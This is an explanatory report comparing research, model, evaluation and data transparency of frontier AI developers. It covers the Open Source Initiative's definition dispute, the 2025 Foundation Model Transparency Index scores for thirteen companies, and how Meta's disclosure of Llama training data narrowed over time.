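# Transparency of frontier AI models: research, model, evaluation and data transparency compared

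## The four kinds of transparency and what each one discloses

Transparency in artificial intelligence means that people outside a company can learn how its systems work, what went into them and how well they perform. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, because a few companies build them and a great many people use them. Those companies disclose different things. One may let anyone download its model but say nothing about its training text, while another may keep its model on its own servers but publish a long account of its safety tests.

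A developer can be open about four things: how it made the model (research transparency), the model itself (model openness), how it tested the model (evaluation transparency) and what it trained the model on (data transparency). This report uses these categories to organize the evidence, but they have no official standing. Laws, academic indexes and industry frameworks each divide the subject differently, and some disclosures fit two categories.

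### From raw text to released model

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets these weights in several steps.

Data transparency covers how a developer collects, filters and mixes its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies annually on 100 points of disclosure, distinguishes the main ways of acquiring data: existing public datasets, web crawling, licensed archives, records of how customers use the developer's products, text that people are commissioned to write, and synthetic text from other models. The developer then filters the collection, for instance by removing duplicates and spam, and decides how much of each kind of data to include.

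Pretraining comes next. The training software presents passages of text, the model predicts what follows, and the software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For a modern model, this takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer therefore trains it further on example answers and rewards it for responses that people or automatic checkers prefer. Research transparency covers the design of the network (its architecture), the methods of both stages and the computing power they used. Data transparency covers the texts used in either stage. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide for a public database of models called the European Open Source AI Index, notes that developers often publish their post-training data but not their pretraining data.

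Evaluation transparency concerns the tests a developer runs on a model before release. These include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and safety tests, such as checking whether the model will help someone build a weapon. Model openness concerns the release itself, in which the developer either offers the model as a service or publishes the weights for download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes a model from the system around it. A hosted chatbot may add a content filter, standing instructions and an interface to the bare model. Testing the chatbot can therefore give different results from testing the weights, so readers of a score need to know which one the developer tested.

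### What counts as disclosure, and who needs it

*Research transparency* means publishing how a developer made a model: its architecture, training stages and methods, compute, and what the developer tried without success. Other researchers need this information to repeat the work, improve on it or explain what they observe. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) argues that without the training data and post-training methods, outside researchers cannot verify a developer's safety claims or fully understand why a model behaves as it does.

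*Model openness* is public access to a model's weights, the code to run it, and a licence that states what people may do with them. Customers want this access to run the model on their own machines, and scientists want it to examine the model's internals. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence. People who download one of these models have no stated permission to use it.

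*Evaluation transparency* means disclosing which tests a developer or outsider ran, on which version of the model, with what method and results, in enough detail for others to check. Customers rely on it to choose between models, and regulators to judge risk. Wan and colleagues count an evaluation as reproducible by outsiders only if the developer publishes both the code and the prompts, the exact inputs it gave the model. They also ask for train-test overlap, the share of test questions that the model had already seen in training. If the overlap is high, a good score may reflect memory more than ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls for public disclosure of how long outside evaluators had with the model, whether the developer paid them, and whether it limited what they could publish.

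*Data transparency* is the disclosure of where training data came from, how the developer filtered and mixed it, what it contains, and whether outsiders can inspect it. The most obvious interest is that of writers, publishers and other rights holders, who want to know whether a company used their work. Bommasani and colleagues give three other reasons for disclosure. Competition regulators may care whether one developer holds an exclusive licence to an important source. The data may contain illegal material, such as images of child abuse. It may also contain text that an attacker planted to corrupt the model.

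Each kind comes in degrees, which a rough three-step scale can capture.

| Kind | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research transparency | Architecture, every training stage, compute, training code, failed attempts | An account of some stages, with gaps in method or compute | A launch announcement without an account of training |
| Model openness | Downloadable weights, code to run them, a licence free of restrictions on use | Downloadable weights under a restrictive licence, or under none | Use only through the service of the developer or a partner |
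| Evaluation transparency | Named tests, model version, tester, code, prompts, results, train-test overlap | Scores with an incomplete account of method | Claims about performance without named tests |
| Data transparency | The dataset, with its sources, mixture and filtering | A list of sources, a mixture or a filtering method | Silence, or a phrase too general to check |

Governments belong to almost all of these audiences. Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons: governments must examine AI products before buying them, they need to know what developers do before they can write sensible rules, and they must decide where to send their limited enforcement staff.

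*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. Only 28% of the users said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy group. The researchers recruited participants through an online panel and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for other people, but the gap is plausible. The survey also covered things users see on the screen, such as source citations and signs of how confident the system is. A developer could disclose everything in the table above without providing either.

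### Information and access

Bommasani and colleagues warn against the common practice of using "open" and "transparent" as synonyms. Wan and colleagues define transparency as public access to information, and openness as public access to at least the model's weights. By these definitions, research, evaluation and data transparency concern access to information, while model openness concerns access to the model itself.

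Anyone who has the weights and the code can see how large the model is and how its parts connect, and can run any test on it. But the weights are numbers produced by training, and nobody can read a list of the training texts off them. The weights also don't contain the developer's test procedure. Someone else can give the model the same benchmark and get a different score, and will not know why unless the developer has published its prompts and settings. Tan and colleagues write that open weights "provide only the finished artifact", whereas the code of ordinary open source software gives a reader the complete blueprint.

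Developers can also disclose information about a model without giving access to it. Wan and colleagues report that Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, kept the weights of its main model private but disclosed how much compute it had used and what the model had cost. They find that developers of open-weight models disclose more on average, but vary so much that releasing weights is a poor guide to what else a developer discloses.

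### Degrees of release and degrees of data disclosure

Basdevant and colleagues sort earlier attempts to define openness into gradients, scores, and yes-or-no tests. Irene Solaiman's 2023 gradient, the best known, runs from closed models through hosted access to downloadable weights and beyond.

What outsiders can do with a model varies widely along that range. A person with a chat window can type questions and read answers. A customer with a programming interface can send thousands of test questions automatically and may be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), but the company still controls the connection. Tan and colleagues point out that the company can monitor outside testers and withdraw their access, and that testers often cannot confirm which version of the model they have reached. Downloadable weights remove these obstacles, but White and colleagues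 note that the developer can then neither withdraw access nor monitor use. Bommasani and colleagues therefore see a trade-off in which open models help science, competition and privacy but may be easier for malicious actors to misuse.

Data disclosure has grades of its own. Blankvoort separates four, each with a different main beneficiary:

- A list of data sources mainly helps people assess rights. A newspaper can look for its own name.
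- The exact mixture, meaning how much of each source went in, mainly serves theoretical study of how data shapes a model.
- The filtering method mainly serves replication, since two teams that start from the same web crawl and filter it differently end up with different data.
- The full dataset mainly serves open-source development.

Few developers provide all four. The European index accepts any one of them as satisfactory, so the developers of two models that it marks as open on data may have disclosed very different things. Blankvoort advises readers to check whether the disclosure suits their purpose. He also warns that many developers build on a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, in which case a claim of full openness holds only if every dataset used at any stage is public. He adds that a dataset under an open licence may still contain copyrighted work, because whoever attached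 the licence may not have owned the contents.

### Two definitions by components

The Model Openness Framework, by White and colleagues, uses a checklist instead of a sliding scale. It lists 17 components of a model's development and arranges them in three classes. Class III, "Open Model", is the entry level and requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card (a short document on a model's uses, limits and performance) and a data card (a similar summary of the dataset). Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, along with the evaluation data. Class I, "Open Science", adds a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and copies of the weights from intermediate points in training.

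The framework separates completeness from openness. Completeness is how many of the components a developer releases, and it rises from class to class. Openness is whether each component carries a suitable open licence, and a restrictive licence disqualifies the component. White and colleagues therefore count GPT-J, a model from the research group EleutherAI under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as open. They count BLOOM, from the BigScience project, as "source-available", because its licence forbids certain uses. Training datasets are an exception, and qualify for Class I under any licence or none, because so little of the world's text carries an open one. Developers classify their own models, and the framework relies on other people to dispute false claims.

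The second checklist is the Open Source AI Definition from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open source software. The initiative released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. Its director called the text a starting point (BigDATAwire, 2024). The definition is based on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To secure them, a developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The description must cover the origin, selection, labelling and filtering of all the data, including data the developer cannot share, and must include where to obtain any data that is public or for sale.

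The two lists have different requirements. A developer can reach Class III without publishing any training code, which the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, and can meet that definition without releasing the dataset, which Class I requires.

### The dispute over data

The initiative's decision to require information about data, but not the data itself, divided the open source community. At least 20 organisations, including Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation, endorsed the definition, according to *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024). Bradley Kuhn, a policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, was one of the objectors. He wrote in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024) that the term no longer meant what most software freedom advocates understand by it. The Conservancy itself thought the text was useful as a set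 of recommendations but premature as a definition.

The critics mainly argue that the freedoms to study and modify a system are meaningless without the complete training data. Barker (2024) made this argument after a discussion at OggCamp, a community conference, where most of those who spoke agreed. One participant compared training data to a programmer's private notes, which nobody expects an open source project to publish, but others rejected the comparison. Defenders of the definition also likened the data to the proprietary system libraries that open source programs have long relied on. A post on the initiative's own forum, *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, replies that a user can run and verify an open program on a closed operating system, whereas a model's output depends entirely on its training data.

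The initiative's replies are partly legal. *Explaining the concept of Data information*, published while the definition was still a draft, gives the example of the Pile, the dataset behind EleutherAI's Pythia models. The Pile went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, though sharing it appeared to be legal in Japan. If the definition required the dataset, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, and might have lost its status when the download disappeared. In federated learning, there is no central dataset to release, because the data stays with the hospitals or devices that hold it. The initiative also worries that a strict rule would burden developers who are open about their data. It suspects that closed developers trained on much the same questionable material, but this is far harder to prove against a company that publishes nothing.

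A more basic disagreement is whether training data plays the role of source code. The Open Source Initiative says in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that it does not. The volunteers who worked on its definition of open source AI judged the training and data-processing code more important than the data for modifying a system. The organisation argues that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, while closed competitors trained on everything else.

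Each side has the stronger case on a different freedom. People who modify a model usually start from its weights and train them further on new examples, which they can do without the original data. But the initiative itself grants that training data is important for studying a model. Only a search of the data, not a description of it, can settle whether a particular novel or test question was in the training set. The definition's threshold also leaves much to judgement. During the draft period, the initiative said that Falcon, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, would fail for lack of data information even under a better licence. It later listed Falcon among the models that would probably pass with a change of licence.

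Most widely used open-weight models would fail either version of the definition, so the dispute makes no difference to them. The initiative's volunteers found that the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, Pythia and three other models met the definition. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because they lacked required components, acceptable legal terms or both.

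### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larkspur releases a language model by posting the weights on Hugging Face with the code to run them, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The accompanying page contains only a table comparing the model's scores on eight named benchmarks with those of three competitors.

Larkspur's model is fully open, since anyone may use, alter and redistribute it. White and colleagues would make the minor objection that weights are data and a software licence suits them poorly, but their framework allows one.

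Research transparency is barely partial. A reader can learn the architecture from the code and files, but not the stages of training, the compute used or which experiments failed. Evaluation transparency is also partial. A reader knows the tests and the results, but not the prompts, the settings, who ran the tests or how many of the questions were in the training data. It is also unclear whether Larkspur tested its competitors' models itself or copied their published figures, which may be based on different methods. There is no data transparency.

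This model does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, though many people would call it open source, because it comes with neither training code nor information about its training data. It also falls short of Class III, the lowest class in the Model Openness Framework, because it lacks a technical report, a model card and a data card. Larkspur could qualify for Class III by writing those three documents and publishing them under an open licence, without releasing any of its training text. An outsider who then ran the same benchmarks and got lower scores still could not tell whether Larkspur had used more favourable prompts.

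## Thirteen companies scored by the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what large AI companies tell the public. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build many products. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three editions of the index, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. They judge each company by a single flagship model.

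The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks every company the same questions, so its results allow a direct comparison between companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek. The total scores need careful interpretation because they combine all four kinds of transparency with many other matters, and two companies can reach similar totals by disclosing different things.

### How the scoring works

The 2025 edition has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and release. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

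Each indicator has a written threshold, and a company that falls short of it gets no point. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, explains each of Anthropic's scores. Claude 4 earned the point for web crawling because Anthropic names its crawler, ClaudeBot, and explains how website owners can block it. It earned no point for data processing methods. Anthropic mentioned removing duplicates and classifying texts, but introduced them with the word "including", so the scorers could not tell whether the list was complete.

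The indicator for basic model properties requires a company to disclose five facts: the model's input types, output types, size, components and architecture. Anthropic disclosed only the first two and scored zero. It objected that it deserved the point, or that the researchers should split the indicator into its parts. The objection has some merit, because a company that discloses two of the five facts gets the same score as one that discloses none. But any customer can find out Claude's input and output types, while only Anthropic can supply the three missing facts.

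Similarly, DeepSeek got no point for its data acquisition methods, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, although the company had described the pretraining data of R1's base model as web pages and e-books without synthetic text. A zero in the index can therefore mean partial disclosure as well as no disclosure.

In spring 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and seven agreed. Seven others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers then wrote the reports for six companies they considered too important to leave out, using those companies' public documents.

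An AI agent built on Claude 4 helped with that search. Wan and colleagues report that, for an average of 13 indicators per company, it found relevant information the human team had missed, and for eight it missed information the team had found. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so people checked its findings and decided all the scores.

Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, making 1,300 decisions in total. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Companies could then respond. On average, they clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, a large gain given the final average of about 41. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. The scores therefore partly measure how much work a company put into answering.

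### The results

| Company | Model | Weights | Main customers | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Businesses | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Businesses | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Businesses | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Both | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Both | Company | 41 |
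| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Businesses | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Both | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Both | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Consumers | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Both | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Both | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Consumers | Researchers | 14 |
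| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Both | Researchers | 14 |

The mean score is 40.69, which the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds to 41. One passage of the paper gives Anthropic and Meta lower scores (43 and 28) than the table does, but only the table's scores produce the published mean.

IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the researchers, notes that IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to give outside parties such as auditors access to it. xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or the steps they took to reduce those risks.

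All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones. No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues expected the next edition to show more disclosure of training data, because EU law now requires a public summary of it.

### The indicators regrouped under the four kinds

The researchers group their indicators by topic, not by research, model, evaluation and data transparency. We regrouped them for this report, and some indicators could go elsewhere. By our count, 20 indicators concern data transparency, meaning how the company acquired and processed its data and what the data contain. Another 18 concern research transparency, which includes computing power, training methods, cost and model design. The 14 on evaluation transparency cover capability tests, risks and safeguards (called mitigations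 in the index). Four concern access to the model.

The remaining 44 indicators fall outside all four kinds of transparency. They cover matters such as release arrangements, usage statistics, rules for users, monitoring after release and whistleblower protection. A company can therefore earn many points without disclosing how it made or tested its model, or what data it used for training.

The table compares four models on the larger topics. The number after each topic is its number of indicators.

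| Kind | Topic in the index | Claude 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | Palmyra X5 | Granite 3.3 | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data acquisition (12) | 25% | 17% | 58% | 100% | 31% |
| Data | Data properties (5) | 0% | 20% | 40% | 100% | 15% |
| Research | Compute (9) | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Research | Model information (4) | 25% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 38% |
| Evaluation | Capabilities (4) | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 40% |
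| Evaluation | Risks (5) | 60% | 20% | 40% | 100% | 32% |
| Evaluation | Mitigations (5) | 80% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 37% |
| Model openness | Downloadable weights (1) | No | Yes | No | Yes | 5 of 13 |

Claude 4 earned eight of the 14 points for evaluation, but only three of the 20 for data and one of the 18 for research. Anthropic earned the three for data by listing the ways it acquires data, naming its crawler, and telling users how it trains on their conversations. None of these disclosures describes what the training data contain. Anthropic scored 80% on mitigations, or four of five points, because it described its safeguards, linked them to particular risks, reported how well they worked and explained how it protects the weights from theft. It missed the fifth point because, like every other company, it did not publish the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests.

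DeepSeek-R1 has nearly the opposite profile. DeepSeek published the model's architecture, the models from which it derived R1, and the type and amount of hardware it used. It scored 75% on model information but only 20% on risks. DeepSeek's disclosures are more useful than Anthropic's to someone who wants to build a similar model, but less useful for learning which dangers the developer tested for. The total scores of 32 and 46 don't show this difference.

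The index's model access topic is a poor measure of model openness because three of its four indicators are unrelated to weights. They cover whether outside researchers can get free credits to use the model, whether the company gives some users special access, and which technical standards the model supports for working with other software. Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 both score 50% on the topic, although anyone can download R1 and only Anthropic and its partners can have a copy of Claude. The single indicator on weights is a better guide, but it doesn't cover training code, which only IBM released.

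Writer scored 72 without publishing its weights. It earned every point for compute, including energy and water use, and seven of the 12 for data acquisition. But at least 35 of its 72 points come from indicators outside the four kinds of transparency compared here, and some of those points are generous. Writer scored 100% on usage data, although no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. The researchers award a point to a company that says it lacks the information and names whoever holds it, and Writer's customers run the model in their own products. A company can therefore earn the point honestly without the public learning how much people use its model.

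### Why companies withhold data and methods

Data properties is the lowest-scoring topic in the index, with an average of 15%. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero because they did not state the amount, languages or subjects of their data, let an outsider inspect it, or explain how to replicate it. Only IBM named the sources from which it licenses data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals between AI companies and publishers.

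The answer recorded for Anthropic on 27 indicators is that the information is proprietary and that secrecy protects its competitive position. Google declined to disclose information on 30 indicators and gave more specific reasons for some of them. It said that details of its training data might help an attacker plant harmful text in that data, and that competitors might work out its approach from compute and model size figures combined with a description of the architecture and a summary of the data.

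Wan and colleagues accept that companies have reasons for secrecy, including the copyright lawsuits over training data, but they think the company's own choice matters more because the scores vary so widely. Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. IBM earned all of them, which it could not have done if competition or the courts made disclosure impossible.

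IBM may have had less to lose by disclosing, however. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7–8 million. The researchers observe that the developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclose the least about it. IBM's score shows that a company selling fairly small models to businesses can disclose nearly everything, but not how much a company would lose by doing the same if it had spent far more on a method its rivals want to copy.

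### Test results that outsiders cannot repeat

All 13 companies except Midjourney published results of capability tests on their flagship models. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat those tests. None of the 13 measured and reported train-test overlap. Wan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the value of test scores as advertising, since a company gains from a high score whether or not anyone can check it.

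Companies have less reason to advertise risks, and a published risk can help someone who later sues. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI both tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published enough for others to repeat the tests. These four and Amazon named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, which gives outside testers a starting point, though each company chooses what goes on its list.

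The same pattern holds for safeguards, where fewer companies gave evidence that an outsider could check than gave a general description. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had added in post-training, five of them matched their safeguards to particular risks, and three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of whether the safeguards worked.

### Open and closed developers

The five companies with open-weight flagships average 50 points, and the eight with closed ones average 35. Open developers also averaged higher in each of the index's three main divisions, with the largest gap in the one on data, compute and other inputs. They scored higher on average in the 2023 and 2024 editions too.

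IBM and AI21 Labs account for this lead. They average about 80, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30, which is below the closed developers' average. (The paper's text gives both 30 and 25.3 as the average for these three companies; their individual scores yield 30.) The median score for open developers is 32, held by DeepSeek, which is lower than the closed developers' median of 37. With only five open developers, one or two unusual scores can decide the comparison.

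DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are also the most prominent open developers of 2025, according to the researchers, so a person who downloads a well-known open-weight model is more likely to get one of theirs than one from AI21 Labs.

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released their models and described the models' design well, but disclosed little about their data or safety tests. On the regrouped indicators, each scored 75% on model information, against 25% for Anthropic and zero for Google, Amazon and OpenAI. On the 14 evaluation indicators, DeepSeek earned four points, Meta three and Alibaba two, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned eight each. On data properties, each of the three earned only the point for stating the amount of data.

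Closed developers also differ among themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except those for the terms on which a company pays people who report flaws and for its policy on deleting users' data. Google and Amazon have similar totals, but on 18 indicators only one of them earned the point.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an outstanding one. They found no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

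### Business customers and self-written reports

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses average 68 points, those that serve both businesses and consumers average 30, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, average 22.5. The researchers classified a company as consumer if it has a phone app but no API of its own for the model, as business if it has an API but no app, and as mixed if it has both.

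The likely explanation is demand from business customers. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know what data the developer used and what safety tests it ran. Few people who use an assistant at home would choose it because it disclosed its data sources. IBM advertises its openness, contrasting its models with ones trained on pirated data.

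But Amazon, which also counts as a business company, scored 39, below Anthropic and Google. All four business companies also wrote their own reports, which itself raises scores. The seven companies that did so averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25.

A company that writes its own report can disclose facts that no search would find, such as the number of people on each team. On 59% of the indicators about data, compute and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points. To test whether this explained the whole gap in scores, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on public information, such as released weights, terms of use or a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that declined to take part were somewhat less open even where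 participation made no difference. The gap on the full index is much wider, partly because of who wrote the reports.

### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but these averages are not comparable because the researchers changed their method twice. Stanford's announcement of the 2025 results nevertheless presents the latest change as a decline in transparency.

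In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same 100 indicators and scored 14 developers instead of 10, but this time the companies wrote reports at the researchers' request. In these reports, each company published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58 therefore came from the researchers' request. The public gained information, but the rise does not show that companies had become more open of their own accord.

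The indicators also changed in 2025. Nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers derived the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many became stricter. In earlier editions a company could earn a point by stating that its language model could do "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in post-training.

The set of companies also changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) average 21.5 points, while the five companies that left must have scored above the 2024 average. Of the nine companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and four others lost fewer than ten each. IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. The nine fell by five or six points on average, about a third of the headline figure. This smaller drop still includes the effects of stricter questions and of Anthropic and Mistral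 not writing their own reports in 2025, as they had in 2024.

Better evidence of decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing what they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Meta once disclosed that it had used 16,000 chips of a particular type, but for Llama 4 it gave the type and total hours of use without the number of chips. Anyone could download Mistral's 2024 flagship model, but its 2025 flagship was closed.

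The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This measure does not depend on the wording of the indicators, though the researchers approached a somewhat different set of companies each year. Some large companies clearly disclose less than they used to, but the change across the industry as a whole is much less certain than the 17-point drop suggests.

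### EleutherAI's objection

In 2023, EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pythia models, published a long criticism of the index's first edition. It argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product, not how transparent a model is. Machine learning researchers generally call work transparent if they can obtain the data, the model and the evaluation procedure. By EleutherAI's count, a project that concentrated on providing these could score as low as 30 out of 100, and releasing weights and training data earned only three points.

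The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, an openly developed model from the BigScience project. The scorers had deducted a point because they found no statement of who owned the computers used to train it, although the accompanying research paper contained one. BLOOM-Z also lost points for not disclosing how many people it affected and in which industries. Nobody can know this about a model that anyone may download and run privately, and EleutherAI argued that tracking users to find out would betray their trust. EleutherAI's corrected score for BLOOM-Z was 85%. The critics acknowledged that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, but the factual errors they listed are easy to check against the published documents.

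OpenAI, by contrast, had disclosed almost nothing about how it made GPT-4, yet the model received half of the points for methods and basic facts about the model, and 48 overall. EleutherAI also feared that a checklist would reward companies with enough staff to write a paragraph for every item, whether or not the paragraphs were useful.

Later editions addressed several of these complaints. Since 2024 developers have been able to submit their own reports, so scorers are less likely to overlook a document. The 2025 edition introduced the rule on code and prompts for reproducible tests. It also has separate points for training code, outside access to the data, and a description that would let others replicate the data. The stricter thresholds affected OpenAI, whose o3 earned no points for model information.

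The central objection still applies to the total score, because downloadable weights are still worth one point in 100, the same as a whistleblower policy. The researchers have also added indicators on staffing, internal oversight and promises to governments, so the index now goes further in judging companies as organisations. The 2025 edition excludes non-profit and academic developers, which avoids the unfairness to projects like BLOOM-Z but also leaves out the fully open models of organisations such as the Allen Institute for AI.

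The broad total score suits a business choosing a supplier, which cares about security reports and terms of use as well as architecture. A scientist who wants to know whether a model can be studied or rebuilt needs the results for separate topics rather than the total. The 2025 edition is considerably more informative on those topics than the first.

### The researchers' own ties

Wan and colleagues disclose several connections to the companies they score. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, all scores were final by then, he had no further part in the project, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Percy Liang was a postdoctoral researcher at Google in 2011–12, later consulted for Microsoft, and co-founded Together AI. Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024, and Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta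 until December 2020. The Stanford institutes that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM.

Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped write the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a document that companies can sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act. The paper finds that signatories score 11.2 points higher on average than other companies. It does not attribute this difference to the code, since the code came out only midway through the scoring.

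IBM's record score of 95 and its partnership with the institutes will invite suspicion. The researchers say that the partnerships had no effect on the scoring. They publish each company's answers and their reasons for giving or refusing each of the 100 points, so readers can check IBM's score themselves.

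## Meta's Llama: published weights, undisclosed data sources

Llama is Meta's series of language models. Meta offered the weights of Llama 1 to researchers in February 2023 and allowed commercial use from Llama 2 onwards. As the weights became easier to get, Meta disclosed less about the sources of its training text.

### From seven named sources to a general description

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gave an unusually specific account of Llama 1's training data. It named seven sources and listed each one's share of training, how many times the model went through it, and its size on disk.

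| Source | Share of training | Passes through the data | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl (web pages) | 67.0% | 1.10 | 3.3 TB |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 15.0% | 1.06 | 783 GB |
| GitHub (code) | 4.5% | 0.64 | 328 GB |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | 83 GB |
| Books (Project Gutenberg and Books3) | 4.5% | 2.23 | 85 GB |
| Scientific preprints | 2.5% | 1.06 | 92 GB |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2.0% | 1.03 | 78 GB |

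In the original LLaMA paper, Meta's researchers described how they filtered the training data. For CommonCrawl, they removed duplicate lines and non-English pages, then trained a classifier to keep pages resembling those that Wikipedia cites as references. They complained that most existing models relied on data that was either private or undocumented, and gave "Books – 2TB" as an example of poor documentation.

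Meta's account of Llama 1's training data was detailed enough for others to try to reconstruct the dataset, as *RedPajama* (2024) describes. But Meta had not published the classifier it used to filter pages or the score below which it discarded them, so the RedPajama team trained its own classifier and chose a cut-off that left about as much text as Meta had reported. The resulting dataset resembles Llama 1's training data but is not a copy of it.

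Meta released Llama 2 five months after Llama 1. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's two trillion tokens of pretraining data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" but names none of the sources. It says that Meta excluded data from its own products, tried to remove sites with a lot of personal information, and gave extra weight to the most factual sources. By contrast, the paper describes fine-tuning at length and reports 3.3 million chip-hours of pretraining, with estimated emissions of 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Meta had become more selective about what it disclosed, and copyright suits over datasets such as Books3 are a plausible motive.

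*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on Llama 3.1, gives much more detail about data processing. For instance, Meta divided its web data into groups of 30 million documents and deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a group. Meta admits that this also removed some good text, but the deletions improved test results. To choose the proportions of the data, Meta trained small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict how a large model would perform. The final mixture was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

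These categories describe the data's subject matter and language but not where the data came from. A newspaper could not use them to find out whether Meta had used its articles, and nobody could use them to rebuild the dataset, as RedPajama tried to do for Llama 1. In terms of Blankvoort's four grades of data disclosure, Meta published much of its filtering method but no longer listed its sources.

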